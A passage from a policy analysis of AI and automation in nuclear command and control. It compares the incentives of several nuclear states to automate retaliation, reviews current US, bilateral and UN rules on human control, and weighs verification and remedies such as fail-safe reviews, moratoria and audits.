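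The risk of a mistaken launch also rises with the number of officers who can launch on their own judgement. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that North Korea may want decentralised command so that its scattered forces stay effective. Suppose ten commanders can each launch if they lose contact with the capital, and each has a 1% chance during a crisis of mistaking a broken link for an attack. The chance that at least one launches by mistake is almost 10%. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned in 2022 that delegating to lower commanders could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

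Kim could still have a secret machine as simple as Perimeter. But he benefits from the word even without one, because an enemy planning to kill him has to consider that retaliation may no longer depend on anyone's choice.

### India and Pakistan

Only North Korea has less warning time than India and Pakistan, whose warning may be too short for faster machines to help. On Blair's timetable, a missile from Islamabad would reach Delhi in less time than American officials would need to set up their emergency conference. A machine that needed four minutes to assess the attack and send an order would have about two minutes to spare, and only if a sensor had detected the launch immediately and the warheads were already on the missiles. Neither country appears to have satellites that detect missile launches, and outside experts believe that both have traditionally stored many of their warheads apart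 from their missiles.

An accident in March 2022 also shows the danger of such a machine. India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew over Pakistan for less than four minutes before crashing. Pakistan did not fire back. A machine built to respond within those minutes would have had to do so before Pakistan could find out that the launch was a mistake.

Both states have a better reason to make sure someone can still give an order after an attack. India's official doctrine promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and in 2003 the government announced that it had approved alternative chains of command for this purpose, but it has not said who belongs to them.

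Pakistan has more to fear from a conventional war than India does, because India's army is larger. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit an air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan has a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, for use against invading troops. Its officials say that control stays central, but in a war Indian troops could overrun the launchers before permission to fire arrived. That creates pressure to give officers in the field the authority to fire. Replacing those officers with a machine would help little, since the machine could be overrun too. It is unknown whether either country uses AI anywhere in its nuclear command.

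### Letters of last resort in Britain and France

Britain's human alternative to automated retaliation is the letter of last resort, which each new prime minister writes by hand. Each of its four missile submarines carries a copy in a safe, for the commander to open if the government appears to have been destroyed. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to historians and former officials, the choices include retaliating, holding back, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

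Britain's submarine force would gain almost nothing from saving minutes. The British government says its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. If a submarine's commander hears nothing from home, he has to interpret the silence, as Perimeter's designers did. One of his checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Because the submarine is hidden, he can spend days on his checks.

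The British prime minister writes a letter of last resort without knowing who will attack or why, and the submarine commander may disobey it. The letter also works only if the submarine can fire without a code from the capital, as British submarines reportedly can. A leader who fears his own officers would not accept that, so Russia, China and North Korea are unlikely to adopt such letters.

France also keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, and its president alone can order nuclear use. If he dies, the president of the Senate takes over his functions under the constitution, but the arrangements for a sudden nuclear attack are secret. Both countries could use AI to help maintain communications or analyse intelligence, but neither has an obvious reason to let it order a launch.

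### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has no public nuclear doctrine. Outside experts generally estimate that it has about 90 warheads, with missiles, aircraft and submarines to deliver them. Its small size makes its leaders and bases vulnerable, but no other state in its region has nuclear weapons.

Israel's armed forces use AI to select conventional targets, but that doesn't mean they use it to select nuclear ones. A government can trust software with thousands of conventional strikes and still leave every nuclear step to humans. Outsiders don't know who would order an Israeli nuclear strike or whether a machine would help.

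### Where the incentives are strongest

North Korea has the strongest reason to arrange for retaliation without its leader. Han estimates that it has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, so even an attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave 6 to 10, enough to devastate South Korean cities. But the order to fire them depends heavily on one man, who could die within minutes. Han thinks North Korea could make 7 to 18 more weapons a year, but that would not solve this problem.

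Kim could give the job to officers, as his law and constitution seem to do, but then he has to trust them while he is alive. Similar distrust probably helped lead Soviet leaders to choose Perimeter. North Korea therefore seems the most plausible state to deliberately automate part of the launch order in future, although the public evidence today favours delegation to people.

Russia has the next strongest reason to automate. It has already automated the transmission of an order and perhaps the release of authority to officers, so replacing those officers would be a smaller technical step for Russia than for any other state. But its large force and its submarines make that step less necessary.

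China's incentive to automate is strongest at the warning and assessment steps. If the Pentagon is right about its plans, China has to turn signals from new sensors into a reliable alarm for one leader within a few minutes, and its officers have little experience doing this. The United States also has reason to automate parts of warning and communications, but it has decades of practice and its forces don't have to launch immediately. Pakistan and India have more to gain from protecting their command posts than from faster software. Britain and France have the least reason to automate for speed.

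North Korea's tests and exercises could reveal changes in how it would launch its nuclear weapons. Testing a rocket that broadcasts launch signals, as the Soviet Union did in 1984, would suggest that North Korea was automating the transmission of orders. An exercise in which a unit fired after losing contact with Pyongyang would suggest that units had standing orders to do so, although outsiders might be unable to tell whether an officer or a program had decided to fire.

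## What do present rules forbid, and could a breach be detected?

The United States, Britain, France and China have all publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but their promises cover different steps of the decision loop. Some cover only the leader's decision, while others also cover the people who assess a warning or carry out an order. None provides for inspections, so a rival has to guess whether a government is keeping its promise.

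### "Informing and executing", or only "deciding"?

The broadest promise, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. That summer, the United States, Britain and France promised human "control and involvement" in the same kinds of action in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

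This wording covers the steps before and after the decision, but none of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical. One of them could send satellite alarms straight to its leader without an officer checking them first, and argue that the check was not critical because radar would later confirm any attack.

President Biden and President Xi used narrower wording when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That covers only the decision, so a government could automate the warning before it and the launch after it without breaking the promise. New Paradigms Forum notes that the two leaders addressed the danger most people think of first, a leader handing his judgement to a machine. War on the Rocks calls the result "modest progress".

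The narrower wording may also permit some forms of automated retaliation. A president using Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could claim to have made the decision by choosing the responses in advance. That claim is much harder to defend under the 2022 promise, because no person would have confirmed the attack or picked which of those responses fitted it.

States have found the broader wording harder to agree on. The United States put it into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then left it out of the version that dozens of states joined that November. The Blueprint for Action, which about 60 states endorsed at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, included it again. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower promise. China may have objected to other parts of the Blueprint, so this is weak evidence that it wants to remain free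 to automate the other steps.

### What American law and Pentagon policy add

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 covers a different part of the loop. It is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The listed safeguards include checking that communications from command authorities are genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's decision.

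Section 1638 covers what happens after the president decides. A program that authenticated an order and fired the missiles with no crew involved would conflict with it. The section does not mention warning or the drafting of options, and it has no penalty or reporting duty. Because it uses the word "should", it is closer to guidance for the Pentagon than to a binding rule.

The current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in January 2023, says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

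The directive has no special rule for nuclear weapons, and most of the nuclear decision loop falls outside it. It mainly covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. That leaves out warning computers, which are not weapons, and missiles that fly to coordinates chosen by planners, which do not select their targets. The directive would cover an American version of Poseidon that hunted for an aircraft carrier. It would not ban the weapon, but senior officials would have to review it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

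### The Senate's proposed ban

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. Section 1647, given in full in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would forbid the secretary of defense from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee describes the provision as turning the Pentagon's review process into law, with a list of "prohibited uses".

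The bill defines "autonomy" as a capability that makes an action automatic, or self-governing within set limits. The ban would therefore cover a timer and a switch as well as machine learning. A rule about AI alone might miss a system as simple as Perimeter.

The ban is otherwise narrow. Like the Biden–Xi statement, it covers the decision to launch, but it leaves out "informing and executing". Arms Control Today notes that it does not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

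All of Section 1647, including its nuclear ban, applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. A program that ordered retaliation against targets chosen years earlier might not count as an autonomous weapon, because it would not select its targets. It could still count as AI that supports a "decision to engage", but the bill defines that term as a determination by a human official. A government lawyer could argue that when a machine decides alone, there is no such decision and the section does not apply. The committee clearly did not intend this reading, and adding a sentence that applies the nuclear ban to every system would prevent it.

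Under a more troubling clause near the end, nothing in the section is to prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. A government would want to automate retaliation in exactly such a crisis, and no court would rule in time, though a judge might well hold that a specific ban outweighs a general clause like this. The clause also describes the whole section as temporary, until the technology needs less oversight, without specifying who would decide that it does.

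The bill would make some breaches easier to find inside the United States. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on the reporting systems airlines use, and report to Congress every year until 2037. But the record would probably not have to include a warning program that falsely reported an attack, because such a program is not part of lethal targeting. The Pentagon office that would check the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

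None of this is law yet. The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew their motion to begin debate, according to BillTrack50. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*). Staff from both chambers began merging the two bills in September anyway. Negotiators were still working in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*), and Legal 500 expected no vote before December.

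Legal 500 does not list the ban on machine launch decisions among the main disputes. Members of both parties supported the ban in committee, which improves its chances, but negotiators can also drop a little-noticed provision with little opposition. According to Legal 500, the overall bill will probably become law, although a senior House Democrat was unsure whether President Trump would sign it.

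### The United Nations and talks between governments

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for humans to control and oversee nuclear command systems that use AI, and for these systems to be kept from independently initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons. More than 100 states voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against.

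They probably opposed the resolution partly because it covers so much. Human control over "the decision" applies to one moment, while control over every command system that uses AI would extend to maintenance programs, message routing and satellite analysis. A government might also dislike non-nuclear states setting rules for its most secret network. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even a state that voted in favour has no legal duty to comply.

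The NPT does not regulate who or what may order a launch. Its review conferences, the latest of which was due in spring 2026, work by consensus and can add political commitments without changing the treaty. Any commitment on AI they adopted would not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on what it calls "super intelligence", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a nuclear crisis if one government had to explain that a program had malfunctioned. But during an alarm, it would help only if someone at each end could answer within a few minutes and the other side would believe them.

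The five nuclear states recognised by the NPT were also consulting each other that autumn, according to a November headline in Arms Control Today. The magazine's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the general principle of human control into working safeguards. The five could start by saying which actions they consider critical. This would reveal little about their equipment but would show whether they mean the same thing by human control.

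### Five cases

The table applies four of the rules to five ways of removing people. It is an unofficial reading of the rules' wording, and government lawyers could dispute several entries.

| What a machine does | 2022 promise | Section 1638 | Biden–Xi | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an alarm to the leader before any officer checks it | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
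| Drafts options that staff then check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Orders retaliation under conditions the leader set in advance | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Disputable | Probably forbidden |
| Authenticates and passes on the leader's order | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Fires the missiles without a crew | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |

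All four rules allow software to draft options as long as a person checks them. But none specifies how long the check must take, or whether the person needs information from outside the software. An officer who approves forty pages in one minute would satisfy the rules' wording but have only nominal control.

Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) made a related complaint, that existing initiatives did not adequately address the new ways decision-support software could lead to escalation. An earlier War on the Rocks article argues more bluntly that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. The article fairly describes what the narrow promises leave out, but it undervalues them. They might still stop a frightened leader from building a dead hand, if his own officials and lawyers take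 them seriously.

### Why a breach would be hard to detect

Past nuclear treaties limited objects such as missiles and silos, which inspectors could count and satellites could photograph. But a program that requires an officer's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, and both could run on the same guarded computer. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

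Inspectors could in theory check the software with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint at every visit would show that the program was the same. But somebody would first have to read the program to know that it was harmless, and a state that let a rival read its launch software would be showing the rival how to attack it. Inspectors also could not tell from the fingerprint whether a second computer in another building ran different software.

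Looking for a physical connection might be easier. Suppose a treaty required every launch order to pass through a device that only a person could operate, with no cable from any computer. Inspectors could confirm that there was no cable without learning any secrets. The size of the network makes this difficult. The American NC3 system has about 250 parts, by one estimate. If one part contained a hidden connection and inspectors examined 25 parts at random, they would have a 10% chance of even examining that part.

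Timing would make a breach even harder to detect, because a leader could keep an automatic mode switched off for years and turn it on in minutes, as Lowther and McGiffin propose. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year until it lapsed in February 2026. If inspectors used all 18 on the right command post, on random days, and the system was on for three days of crisis, the chance that any visit fell within those days would be about 14%. In practice it would be close to zero, because no government would admit foreign inspectors to its command post during a nuclear crisis.

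A treaty could therefore try to ban the ability to launch automatically, whether or not it is switched on. Building that ability takes longer than switching it on and leaves more evidence, including contracts, training courses and tests. But a rival can easily misread such evidence, as American intelligence did with Perimeter's rehearsal in 1984. Western readers got a detailed account of Perimeter only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and people who had worked on such systems were willing to talk.

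Some changes would be easier to detect than others. If the United States stopped sending crews to its Minuteman launch centres, satellite analysts and local residents would eventually notice. An uncrewed torpedo needs sea trials, which could also be observed. If a warning centre replaced six of its eight officers with software, it would look the same in satellite images, but its own country's legislature could find the missing posts in a staffing table. Domestic auditors therefore have a much better chance than a foreign government of detecting a breach at that step.

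Secrecy also hurts a state that keeps its promise. The state can invite visitors to watch officers turn keys in an exercise, but this doesn't rule out that a machine could launch the missiles too, so a rival who expects the worst will not be reassured. Even a leader's public confession to a breach would be unreliable evidence, because the leader may be bluffing.

### Fail-safe reviews

Because foreign inspection is so difficult, most proposed remedies rely on each state to examine itself. In a fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends to every nuclear-armed state, a government searches its own weapons and command systems for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could cause a launch. A state can do this without a treaty and without revealing its secrets. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it has good reason to fix it, whatever its rivals do.

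The reviews can work only if they are frequent. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in late 2021, about thirty years later. Software changes much more often than that. If a review left no flaws, but engineers then updated the software every month and one update in ten introduced a serious flaw, the software would have about six serious flaws after five years.

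Shanahan argues that no existing model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, so he considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient. A review can find a bad cable or a missing check, but it is much less likely to find two programs that each work correctly alone and produce a disaster together only when half the network has failed. Shanahan takes this as a reason for great caution about adding AI at all. Reviews are still worth doing, because many of the known false alarms had simple causes that somebody could have found beforehand.

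### Assessing risks before adopting a system

The Federation of American Scientists wants a framework for judging the risks of AI in nuclear command before the military adopts it. Because this assessment would come earlier than a fail-safe review, the military could still easily refuse a system. The framework could also distinguish between different uses of AI. The Federation thinks that AI could improve stability by processing warning data faster and giving leaders more time, but that using it to track another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race.

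That example shows a weakness in any purely national framework. Suppose a new program finds Chinese submarines reliably, resists hackers and never raises a false alarm. An American assessor looking for technical faults would rate it highly, but the danger lies in how China would react to losing confidence in its submarines. A useful framework would have to count the other side's fear as a risk, and a military may be reluctant to reject a weapon for working too well.

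The probabilities would also be guesses. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of a failure somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in ten million, that range spans a factor of 10,000, and the final score depends mostly on which figure the assessor picks. The framework would still be worth having if it made officials write down their assumptions, because a later reviewer could see which ones had turned out wrong.

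### A moratorium on high-risk models

The European Leadership Network, a London-based research group, has proposed a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command. The moratorium would allow time for testing, and governments could start it with a joint announcement. It also fits how states already behave, since none has admitted to giving such a model an important nuclear role. Hruby and Miller also advise states to avoid using AI for automated retaliation, which they call "highly risky".

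The signatories would have to agree on what "high-risk" means. If they define it by the type of model, the moratorium could block a program that recognises sunlight on clouds and prevents another false alarm like the one in 1983, but it would not cover a simple rule that triggers a launch after several explosions. It would be better to define risk by what the system does, so that the moratorium covers anything able to order a launch and still allows image analysis.

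Even a well-drafted moratorium would not cover AI outside the nuclear system, such as an ordinary language model whose summary of intercepted messages ends up in the president's briefing. Rules about labelling AI-written intelligence could help, but the labels would sometimes get lost in a large organisation.

A moratorium is also no easier to verify than the promises governments have already made. A suspicious state might keep developing its own system in secret in case its rival was doing the same. But a rival's dead hand gives a state little reason to build its own, so the United States would lose almost nothing by renouncing automated launch even if Russia cheated.

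### Regular reports and audits

Kimball proposes that military officials from the nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. Independent auditors would then check whether they followed good practice.

Reports would be most useful if they covered people as well as software. A government could state how many officers assess a warning, how long they have, and how often they reject the software's conclusion in exercises. If that share fell from 10% to 0.1% over five years, either the software had improved greatly or the officers had stopped checking, and an auditor could find out which by planting errors.

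Governments will resist publishing such numbers, and they have some reason to. An enemy who knew that two officers had ninety seconds to check an alarm would know whom to deceive and how quickly. Auditors with security clearances could give the details to a legislature in private, as Congress's auditors did after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. That works less well in Russia, China or North Korea, where no independent body can make the military answer questions. Reports from democracies alone would probably do little to reassure anyone about the states with the strongest reasons to automate.

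### Giving leaders more time

Kimball also wants the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, and to agree that nuclear weapons are only for deterring nuclear attack. If a president planned to wait until an attack was over before responding, officers could spend an hour checking a doubtful alarm. The other remedies leave the deadline in place and are meant to help people or machines perform better within it.

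A state can drop launch on warning by changing its plans, but a rival can't see that change any more than it can see software. Physical measures are more convincing. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles and needed a day to put them back, no program could launch those missiles armed within minutes. Inspectors would check that the missiles carried no warheads, which they know how to do, instead of reading code.

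The usual objection to waiting is that it puts the silo missiles at risk. This objection is weak for the United States as long as its submarines are safe. It is much stronger for North Korea, because its leader would be giving up the option that worries his enemies most, and an extra hour would not help him if he expects to be dead by then.

Separating the warheads could also start a race to reattach them in a crisis. If one side needs six hours to do this and the other needs 24, the slower side has a reason to begin early. Each would see the other's trucks moving and might mistake a precaution for an attack. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing on similar delays and leaving some submarines at sea, ready to retaliate. Those submarines would still depend on a command system whose software outsiders could not inspect.
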